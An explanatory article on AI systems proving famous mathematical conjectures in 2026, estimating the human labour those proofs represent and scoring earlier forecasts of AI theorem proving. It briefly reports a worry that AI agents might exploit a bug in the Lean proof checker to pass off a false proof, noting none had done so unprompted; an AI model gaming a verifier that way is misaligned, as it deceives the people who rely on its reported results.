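| October–November 2026 | Yang–Mills theory exists, without the mass gap | Unreleased OpenAI model | Written proof by 9 September, Lean proof by 16 October | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean theorem matches the claim |
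| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, steered by Alpöge | About six weeks | Certified on 21 November; no full readable proof |

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI's early successes were mostly on the easier ones. The unit distance problem, which is much better known, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and believed that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε > 0.

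In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians gave a shorter version of the argument and calculated an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive ε, however small, refutes the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that.

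Two more old conjectures were settled in July. AI proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final. That conjecture concerns when a transformation given by polynomials can be undone by other polynomials.

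The Navier–Stokes result in September started a dispute. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge were also using this approach, and announced a related result for the simpler Euler equations the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reported.

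Scientific American considers the prize problem solved as written, but many experts have in mind a version without the outside force, and nobody knows whether the method extends to that version. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement.

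### Successes without a count of failures

A company can announce several impressive proofs even if it fails on nearly all of the hundreds of open problems it tries. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, said in May that the best autonomous mathematics by AI had come from working through whole lists of problems. His co-author Melanie Matchett Wood warned that the unit distance result does not show all the times AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong.

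If an AI system has the same chance p of solving each problem on a list, its chance of solving at least one of N problems is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance of failing on one problem, so (1 − p)^N is the chance of failing on all of them.

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open Erdős problems, with a fixed budget of $300 or 72 hours for each, and counted the failures as well as the successes. Astra solved two, or about 3%, although with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%. At 3%, a company needs to try only 23 problems for an even chance of at least one proof.

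| Chance on each problem | 10 problems | 100 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A system that solves 0.1% of problems would probably solve none of Epoch's 68, but a company that ran it on a thousand similar problems would more likely than not have a proof to announce. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of results (Understanding AI counts 706), but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the company tried.

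Epoch's 3% is also limited by the $300 budget, which would buy two hours of a person's time at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled labour. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost of the Navier–Stokes result as $15 million, which is 50,000 times as much. Astra might well have solved more of the 68 problems with a larger budget.

Some problems take very little computing to solve. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stalled for at least a decade, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the stated computing cost of all ten as about $2,000. That is about $200 per result, whereas Epoch's test could have cost up to about $10,000 per solution. Either OpenAI's problems were easier for AI or the $2,000 leaves out failed attempts.

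Selection explains the Millennium Prize results less well, because the Clay institute chose those problems in 2000 and only six were still open. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people could ask whether AI's earlier results were just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he says people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades.

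The formula partly supports him. If AI had a 3% chance on each of the six open problems, its chance of solving at least one would be 17%, and its chance of solving three or more would be about 1 in 2,000. By December it had solved one, arguably solved another and half-solved a third. Given what the companies were willing to spend, its chances were probably well above 3%, at least on the problems they chose.

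### Old problems with short solutions

Nobody had settled the unit distance conjecture in 80 years, but it didn't necessarily need 80 years of work. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that a complete argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a first graduate course in algebraic number theory.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains how people could have missed the disproof. Finding it required someone to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's original construction to other number systems, and know the relevant theory well enough to see that existing results would complete the disproof. If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

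The natural way to extend the construction also looks hopeless. Erdős used a square grid, which one can treat as the whole numbers of a larger number system. Will Sawin shows that replacing this system with another fixed one and letting the set of points grow gives the same bound Erdős had, so a mathematician who tried this would have seen no reason to continue. OpenAI's model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of letting the complexity increase but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

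Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. She doesn't say how long that was, but a week from each of the nine would come to 360 hours. Her estimate assumes that someone has brought together the right specialists and that they already know to look for a counterexample. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so the field's total effort must have been many times larger.

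A long AI proof can also turn out to have a much shorter version. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to prove this. By early November, mathematicians working with AI had simplified the argument, and one version, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, was three pages long, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

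A three-page proof may take years to find. Granville didn't succeed, and 2,000 hours, or one working year, would be a low estimate of the time he spent trying. Someone who already had the central idea might have finished the proof in a week. The result is therefore a good candidate for thousand-hour work only if we count the whole search, including failed attempts.

### Measuring difficulty by the length of a hint

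Gowers suggests a measure of difficulty that doesn't require choosing between these counts. On this measure, a proof's difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after the standard measure of how briefly a piece of data can be described. The idea came out of discussions in the automatic theorem proving group he runs at Cambridge.

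Imagine a book that translates strings of 0s and 1s into hints, with the most frequently useful hints given the shortest codes. An expert without a hint of k bits could still try every possible string of that length, and there are 2^k of them. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like:

difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hint is known.

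Suppose it takes a person an hour to rule out a wrong hint. A ten-bit hint has 1,024 possible values, so trying them all would take about 1,000 hours. In this simple model, each additional bit doubles the human hours needed, so hint lengths could in principle be compared with time horizons. But real experts don't search blindly, and some hints take far longer than an hour to test.

Surprising hints should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem and had never thought of trying to disprove it. Surprise is usually measured as −log₂ q bits for an event with probability q, so if experts had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would have been worth 4.3 bits.

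For the unit distance disproof, Gowers imagines starting with that hint and then suggesting a generalisation of Erdős's grid. Sawin proposed a further hint, to use number systems of increasing complexity but keep the prime factors bounded in size. More might be needed, but Gowers has the impression that the hints are fairly short in total. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 proof of a related conjecture would have needed a much longer hint, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

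The measure may explain why AI does well on some famous problems. A system that knows most of the literature and can make many failed attempts can search through a lot of short hints. Scientific American reported that in August Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, with 60 subordinate copies of itself vetting them. Its human supervisors gave it little more than encouragement. A blind search for a ten-bit hint would fail about 500 times on average, which is roughly in line with Claude's 650 failures.

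A number theorist would need 5,200 hours to reject the 650 failed ideas if each took a full eight-hour day, but only 325 hours if each took half an hour. Many of the ideas were presumably close variants of one another, or ones that an expert would have dismissed immediately, so the August search is weak evidence of thousand-hour work.

Gowers also predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss afterwards as easier than expected. The Yang–Mills and Riemann results are the most plausible examples so far.

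### Yang–Mills: the best case for long labour

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics, without approximations, and a proof that it has a mass gap, which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first.

*Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company's announcement that its models wrote a proof by 9 September 2026 and finished the Lean version on 16 October. Mint reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and the Lean version is around a million lines. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematical physicist at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s.

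Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished this step by the 1990s. If he is right, the step needed an enormous amount of work along a known route but no new idea. The hint would be short, but t, the time to reconstruct the proof, would be very long.

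Ten people working full time for five years would put in 100,000 hours. Witten made his remark in passing, after the proof existed, when a problem can look more tractable than it did before. But even if 100,000 hours were 50 times too high, the step would still have taken 2,000 hours. Just writing up the proof would have taken a mathematician 1,147 hours at one finished page an hour, which would be remarkably fast.

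The remark also implies that ten people could have shared the work, but it seems very unlikely that they could have split the proof into pieces of a few days each. Each person would still have had to work 10,000 of the 100,000 hours, and the ten would have had to build on one another's estimates. This matters because METR does not count a collection of separate short tasks as a long one.

The checking was less straightforward than for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib had no statement to compare with the theorem. A committee of five physicists therefore had to decide whether OpenAI had proved what it announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that the company's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote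 stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

The missing credit affects the estimate of hours because an AI system that starts from Balaban's papers has a shorter task than Balaban had. It should be compared with a specialist who starts from the same papers. Witten's remark is close to that comparison because it is about finishing Balaban's programme. He expects no such head start for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

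On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, including parts it had not yet assessed, which should not count as established. OpenAI also says it has an existence proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists the same announcement's further claims in mathematics and computer science, for which OpenAI had appointed separate groups of experts.

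### What Alpöge and Claude supplied

The Riemann proof is the most famous of the results, but a skilled person guided it from the beginning. As a student, Alpöge had planned to take on the problem decades later, and he had tried to learn every tool that might help. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's published timeline starts on 6 October with a determinant from OpenAI's release, so the project also began with another company's AI result. The timeline ends with the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November.

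Alpöge says he supplied the strategy. He saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for ordinary whole numbers. The proof considers primes up to some size X, and Claude suggested that the chain of transformations should have √X links. For primes up to a million, that is about 1,000 links. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions like this.

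Claude also supplied expertise that Alpöge lacked. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits he has limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, a specialised part of number theory that the proof uses. He took his description of the parts Claude worked out from a machine-written summary, and he warns in a footnote that the description "might make zero sense". If he cannot yet explain those parts, he could not have supplied them in detail.

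In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage guesses that Alpöge's success comes partly from skill in using AI and partly from better models and more computing power, but is unsure how much each contributed. Giving the same model to several number theorists, with and without Alpöge's plan, would help to separate the two. Until someone does that, nobody can tell whether Claude would have found the plan on its own, or how long it would have taken.

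Claude's share of the work should be measured by how long a specialist with Alpöge's plan would need to finish the proof alone, not by the six weeks that Alpöge spent with Claude. It would be less than thousand-hour work only if the specialist could finish within six months. This seems unlikely, because the argument draws on so many parts of number theory, and Alpöge himself calls it incredibly long.

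The line count is much weaker evidence. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts it at 17,374,215. A person who wrote 100 lines every working day would need about 700 years to write that much, which isn't a sensible estimate of how long the task would take. Alpöge says the code is "full of garbage" and much of it may prove unnecessary, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The 250,000-page written version that many newspapers reported was a joke.

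One can try to correct for this with the de Bruijn factor, which Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, defines as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The Yang–Mills proof has roughly 870 lines of Lean for each written page. At the same ratio, the Riemann code would correspond to about 20,000 pages. But the Landau–Siegel proof shrank to three pages within about a month, and Alpöge expects his own argument to become much simpler too. If it shrinks to 50 pages, it will be harder to believe that those pages needed 1,000 hours of work, although finding them might still have taken far longer.

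There is much less doubt that the proof is correct, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One of the proof checkers they used was con-leche. Its creator explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that people had begun to worry AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean when they could not find a real proof. He has not yet seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

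According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verified theorems now also include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but they do not cover all the broader families mathematicians have considered.

A human comparison may eventually come from Alessandro Masullo, who has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. Mathematicians are still examining it, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, a record of the time he spent would be the closest thing to a measured human time for the Riemann hypothesis, though for one person and a different proof.

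### Which results were thousand-hour work?

Yang–Mills existence is the best candidate for thousand-hour work. The proof is very long, a leading expert attributes the delay to the amount of labour, and an estimate based on his remark stays above 1,000 hours even after a large reduction. The Riemann hypothesis is the next best candidate. It is clearly difficult, but Alpöge did some of the most valuable work, and a drastic simplification could lower the estimate for Claude's part.

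It is harder to tell whether the forced Navier–Stokes result was thousand-hour work. If all 10,000 AI systems that ENTER.CO mentions ran for the full 88 hours, they ran for 880,000 hours in total. At METR's wage, $15 million would pay for 100,000 hours of human work. These figures measure the resources OpenAI used, which can be large even for an easy problem if the search is inefficient. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found the approach, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were making progress with it. Buckmaster doubts that a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. If OpenAI's prompt pointed the agents towards it, the remaining task was shorter than the problem's fame suggests, though still plausibly more than 1,000 hours.

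The unit distance disproof would probably take a well-chosen team less than 1,000 hours if they knew to look for a counterexample, but it could easily take longer than that for a single mathematician who starts with only the question. The Jacobian result could be similar, since one counterexample is enough and can be quick to check once found. Erdős problem 124 is not a serious candidate for thousand-hour work.

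Even if all three of the best candidates were thousand-hour tasks, that would not show that AI has a thousand-hour horizon. By Hilton's formula, p = h / (h + t), a success rate of 2 in 68 means that the typical problem takes roughly 33 times as long as the system's 50% horizon. If a typical problem on Epoch's list would take a person 1,000 hours, Astra's horizon for such problems is about 30 hours, close to the 40 hours reported for its software work. For the horizon to be 1,000 hours, the typical problem would have to take 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. Some of Erdős's problems may be that hard, but it would be surprising if most were, since people had barely tried some of them.

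This calculation applies to attempts that cost at most $300. Nobody has measured the success rate at the budgets used for the famous proofs, and spending $15 million on each of Epoch's 68 problems would cost about $1 billion. A smaller test could still be informative. Specialists would choose 20 open problems in advance and record an estimate of about 1,000 human hours for each. A company would then spend up to $100,000 on each problem and report all the results, for a total cost of at most $2 million. An AI system with a true success rate of 50% would solve between 6 and 14 of the problems about 96% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would usually solve none or one.

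## How well did surveys, markets and experts predict AI theorem proving?

Most published forecasts predicted that important AI proofs would come years or decades later than they did. Some of those forecasts were still unresolved in December 2026 because they require publication in a journal or a decision by the Clay Mathematics Institute. A few forecasters were right, including some who gave low odds for dates that have since passed.

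### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when AI would be able to do various tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Two of the 39 tasks concerned research mathematics. One was to "prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and the other was to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem.

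Each task received about 250 answers. Half of the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 22 years (2045) for publishable theorems and after 27 years (2050) for the long-standing problems.

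A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, even if no one had done it yet. The first milestone was therefore met no later than May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the company's claim that AI had never before solved such a prominent open problem autonomously, and Gowers thought the paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. The survey's forecast was about 19 years too late. This conclusion is less certain if the milestone also requires AI to produce such theorems routinely and to choose them itself.

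The researchers' 50% date of 2045 would imply about a 9% chance of success within three years, by 2026, if the chance were the same every year. But they expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house after 17 years and write a high-quality machine-learning paper after 19, both before it could prove theorems publishable in top journals.

The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question. When they asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers asked to name years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The published dates combine both groups' answers.

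Earlier surveys show little sign that the researchers were correcting their views on mathematics. The typical predicted date for publishable theorems hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, from 2016, argued that milestones expected within a decade would show how reliable the experts were. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates for 15 of that survey's 18 tasks had moved later by 2023.

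### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, which also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who predicted very accurately in earlier tournaments.

In August and September 2025, the institute asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

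Those who gave high odds often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low odds pointed out that AI solved under 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, or argued that solving a Millennium problem would require an entirely new kind of AI. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

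The question requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, and the Clay Institute to accept the solution. The Riemann proof would very likely meet the first condition, but the institute's two-year wait rules out the second before the end of 2027. The experts' 10% for that date will therefore count as a good forecast, even though AI helped to solve the problem in 2026.

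Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

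Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The scores for 2030 would be:

| Forecast for 2030 | Clay accepts in time | Clay does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029. But the institute took seven years after publication to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would make the median expert's forecast look better than Mayland's. The proof would be the same in either case, so the score would partly measure how well each of them had predicted the institute's procedures.

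### Metaculus and play-money markets

Metaculus is a website that combines probability forecasts from its users. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about who solves the next problem, not when. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 230 people was a 38% chance that AI would solve it. Since the Riemann proof was a joint effort, the answer depends on whether "by AI" allows a mathematician to guide the work, or whether OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result counts.

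Metaculus' stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In August 2025, the median forecast was August 2035. By June 2026, it had moved back four months to December 2035, although OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Only 17 or 18 people had made a forecast, so one person joining or leaving could have moved the median. By December 2026, no result had clearly met the question's terms.

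Some low forecasts were correct. In November 2024, the median forecast was 1% on *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa with a deadline of July 2025. AI solved none by then. The forecast deserves credit, although someone who expected no progress for a century would also have been right.

Play-money markets, where people trade shares in possible outcomes for points, gave earlier dates than the surveys but disagreed with one another. In July 2025, traders in one market called *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution in 2025–2029 at 55%. Traders in a second market with the same title put it at 31%, and the expected date there was March 2034. Both descriptions mention a formally accepted proof. The 24-point gap on practically the same question suggests that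 small markets like these depend heavily on who happens to trade in them.

The odds were still modest in April 2026. An automated summary by Octagon AI reported the market's odds of a new solution to any Millennium Prize Problem, with or without AI, as 17% before 2029, 33% before 2030 and 57% before 2035. These figures are second-hand, and traders may have allowed for the delay before the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof.

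### Base rates from past conjectures

Forecasters can also start from how long similar problems have stayed open. The simplest model assumes that mathematicians have the same chance of solving a given problem every year. The chance that it is still open after t years is then:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly solution rate per problem, estimated as the number of solutions divided by the total years the problems were open. With n problems, the chance that someone solves at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−nλt).

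The Clay Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one after about three years, and the other six were still open in 2025. That is one solution in 153 problem-years, so λ, the rate of solution, is about 0.65% a year. Mayland objected to starting the count in 2000, because the problems are about 100 years old on average. Counting their full age gives one solution in about 700 problem-years, which lowers λ to about 0.14% a year.

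| Chance of at least one more solution | Counting from 2000 | Counting 100 years per problem |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 4% |
| By 2040 | 44% | 12% |

The experts' 20% for 2030 is close to the figure in the first column. Many of the more sceptical experts argued from the single solution in 25 years, but the group can't simply have copied that base rate, because their question also required that AI help with the solution and that the institute accept it.

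The base rate depends on the problems themselves and on how many mathematicians tried to solve them, for how long and with which methods. At the higher of the two rates, the chance of at least one solution in a given year is about 4%. That chance would rise to 32% if AI multiplied the rate by ten, and to 98% if AI multiplied it by a hundred. Forecasters can't work out which multiplier to use from records of human work.

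Extrapolation can work well when the growing resource is also what limits progress. Litt told Epoch AI that some computational number theorists use the growth in computing power to predict, with reasonable accuracy, the year in which someone will solve a problem. One such problem is writing particular whole numbers as the sum of three cubes. The search method is known, so progress depends only on how much searching a computer can do. The Riemann hypothesis also needed new ideas, and nobody could predict when they would come. By Litt's account, after André Weil proved the analogous statement for curves, mathematicians expected a proof of the hypothesis soon, and they were wrong by many decades.

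### Predictions by individuals

Litt made several forecasts in that interview, before the major proofs of 2026. He gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, more than twice what the higher base rate implies. He reasoned that Weil's work showed roughly what a proof should look like, and that one of the many attempts to carry its steps over to whole numbers might succeed. Alpöge's proof also began from an argument about curves, so Litt was right about the general direction. The proof came within about a year, but one event can't show that 15% was the wrong probability.

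Litt also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years. The Riemann proof is consistent with that forecast because Alpöge steered it. The forecast was wrong, however, if one accepts that the forced Navier–Stokes result was autonomous and solves the prize problem. In a third forecast, part of a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who helped create FrontierMath, Litt gave a 25% chance that by early 2030 AI would be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals* on its own, repeatedly and for about $100,000 each. He later thought 25% was a little low. OpenAI's October results may already meet the bet's terms, if enough of them are that good.

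Litt was right about easier problems. He had expected that within a year AI would resolve some "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that someone had stated in print and spent at least a few hours on. By April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described some AI results as comparable to those in professional journals, though none was yet a major breakthrough.

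That was much sooner than one participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion had expected around the end of 2025. He guessed that AI would need about five years to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4 and six to nine years to make real contributions to research, meaning proofs good enough for credible mid-ranking journals. Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals* lists five AI-assisted papers that had passed peer review, although the short notice doesn't include how much people contributed. He was the optimist in the discussion. His opponent doubted that FrontierMath scores were evidence about research at all and declined to give a probability, so that view can't be scored.

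Hassabis came closest on the date of a Millennium result. In January 2025 he forecast one from his own project in a year and a half, or July 2026. OpenAI, a rival, announced its Navier–Stokes result that September, on a problem that press reports after his forecast had linked to DeepMind. Experts dispute whether the result settles the prize question.

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in October 2026, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that people and AI might settle the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge released the proof the following month. Tao's prediction was technically correct, but few people who heard it would have expected a proof within weeks. The same article mentions unnamed forecasters who had expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

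Jacob Tsimerman went much further in a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where he had received a Fields Medal. He predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he felt "quite confident" this would happen very shortly.

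In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls the prediction irresponsible and argues that even correct proofs of famous conjectures don't show that AI can invent concepts. His example is the fifth-degree equation. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it, but Évariste Galois explained why through the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. By this standard, AI had produced results like Abel's by December 2026, and a fair test of Tsimerman's forecast would be whether AI produces work like Galois's.

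### The scores

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Acceptance" means whatever approval each forecast required, such as journal publication or the Clay institute's decision.

| Forecast | Autonomy | Importance | Acceptance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: theorems for top journals, 50% by 2045 | Met | Met | Met in experts' opinion | About 19 years late |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: Millennium-type problem, 50% by 2050 | Disputed | Met | None required | About 24 years late if AI may have help |
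| LEAP experts, 2025: AI helps with a Millennium problem, 20% by 2030 | Help is enough | Met | Not met | Open, but low in substance |
| isinlor's question, 2025: AI solves the next Millennium problem, 38% | Disputed | Met | Prize undecided | Open |
| Metaculus, June 2026: independent solution in a journal, December 2035 | Disputed | Disputed | Not met | Open |
| clearthis and Caracoa's question, 2024: solution before July 2025, 1% | Not met | Not met | Not met | Right |
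| First play-money market, July 2025: 55% for 2025–2029 | Disputed | Met | Not met | Open, probably about right |
| Hassabis, January 2025: Millennium problem within 18 months | Help allowed | Disputed | Not met | Two months early, wrong company |
| Litt: Riemann hypothesis within ten years, 15% | Not required | Met | Met by Lean check | Happened within about a year |
| Forum participant: journal-quality proofs in six to nine years | Unclear | Met | Met | At least five years late |
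| Gowers, May 2026: AI soon solves problems that are hard to dismiss | Disputed | Met | None required | Right |
| Tsimerman, July 2026: superhuman within a few years | Not met | Not met | None required | Open |
| Tao, October 2026: Riemann hypothesis by 2050 | Not required | Met | Met by Lean check | Right, 24 years before the limit |

Autonomy is the hardest criterion to judge, because companies rarely publish everything their staff did. Scientific American's *As AI Keeps Improving, Mathematicians Struggle to Foretell Their Own Future* reports that First Proof's second round will require access and transparency from participating AI companies. Comparable records of staff involvement in the 2026 proofs would settle several of the disputed entries.

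Nearly all the late forecasts in the table missed the same few months of rapid progress, so they are closer to one large surprise than to half a dozen independent failures.

### Why were most forecasts late?

Forecasters tended to judge how hard a problem would be for AI by how hard it was for people. Mayland warned himself against this, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. The LEAP experts who gave low odds expected a Millennium problem to need deep conceptual breakthroughs. But much of the difficulty in several of the AI proofs lay elsewhere, for example in combining known results that few people had thought to combine, or in carrying out an enormous calculation using a known approach. Litt had said that many open problems mainly lacked attention, since perhaps ten people understood the words in the statement.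 Companies can pay for AI to give such problems a lot of attention, but few of the forecasts allowed for how much they would spend.

Anchoring on the rate at which humans prove theorems made this worse. A century without a proof is good evidence that mathematicians working in the usual way will probably not find one next year, but it is much weaker evidence about what thousands of AI agents will do. A forecaster who relied on it would not have changed the rate until AI produced its first major proofs.

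Many forecasters also updated slowly. In a 2025 round of the panel, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but AI saturated its hardest tier about a year after the forecast. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of more than 260 young mathematicians, describes AI as improving at proofs faster than most of them were prepared for. OpenAI released its hundreds of October results just after the survey closed.

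*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias should have made the forecasts too early, so it doesn't explain why they were too late. If the surveys did have this bias, the typical AI researcher's expectations for AI in mathematics were even further from what happened.

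## Why do forecasts of automated AI research depend on very long tasks?

An AI system that could do the work of an AI company's own researchers would help build its successor, which might then do the same work faster. To predict when this will happen, forecasters need a test for when AI can take over the work, and since 2025 several have used a required time horizon. Engineers at these companies spend months on projects whose later steps depend on earlier ones, so an AI system that loses track after a day could help them but not replace them.

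### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates dates for an early step in that scenario, the superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers the programming in AI research but not choosing which experiments to run.

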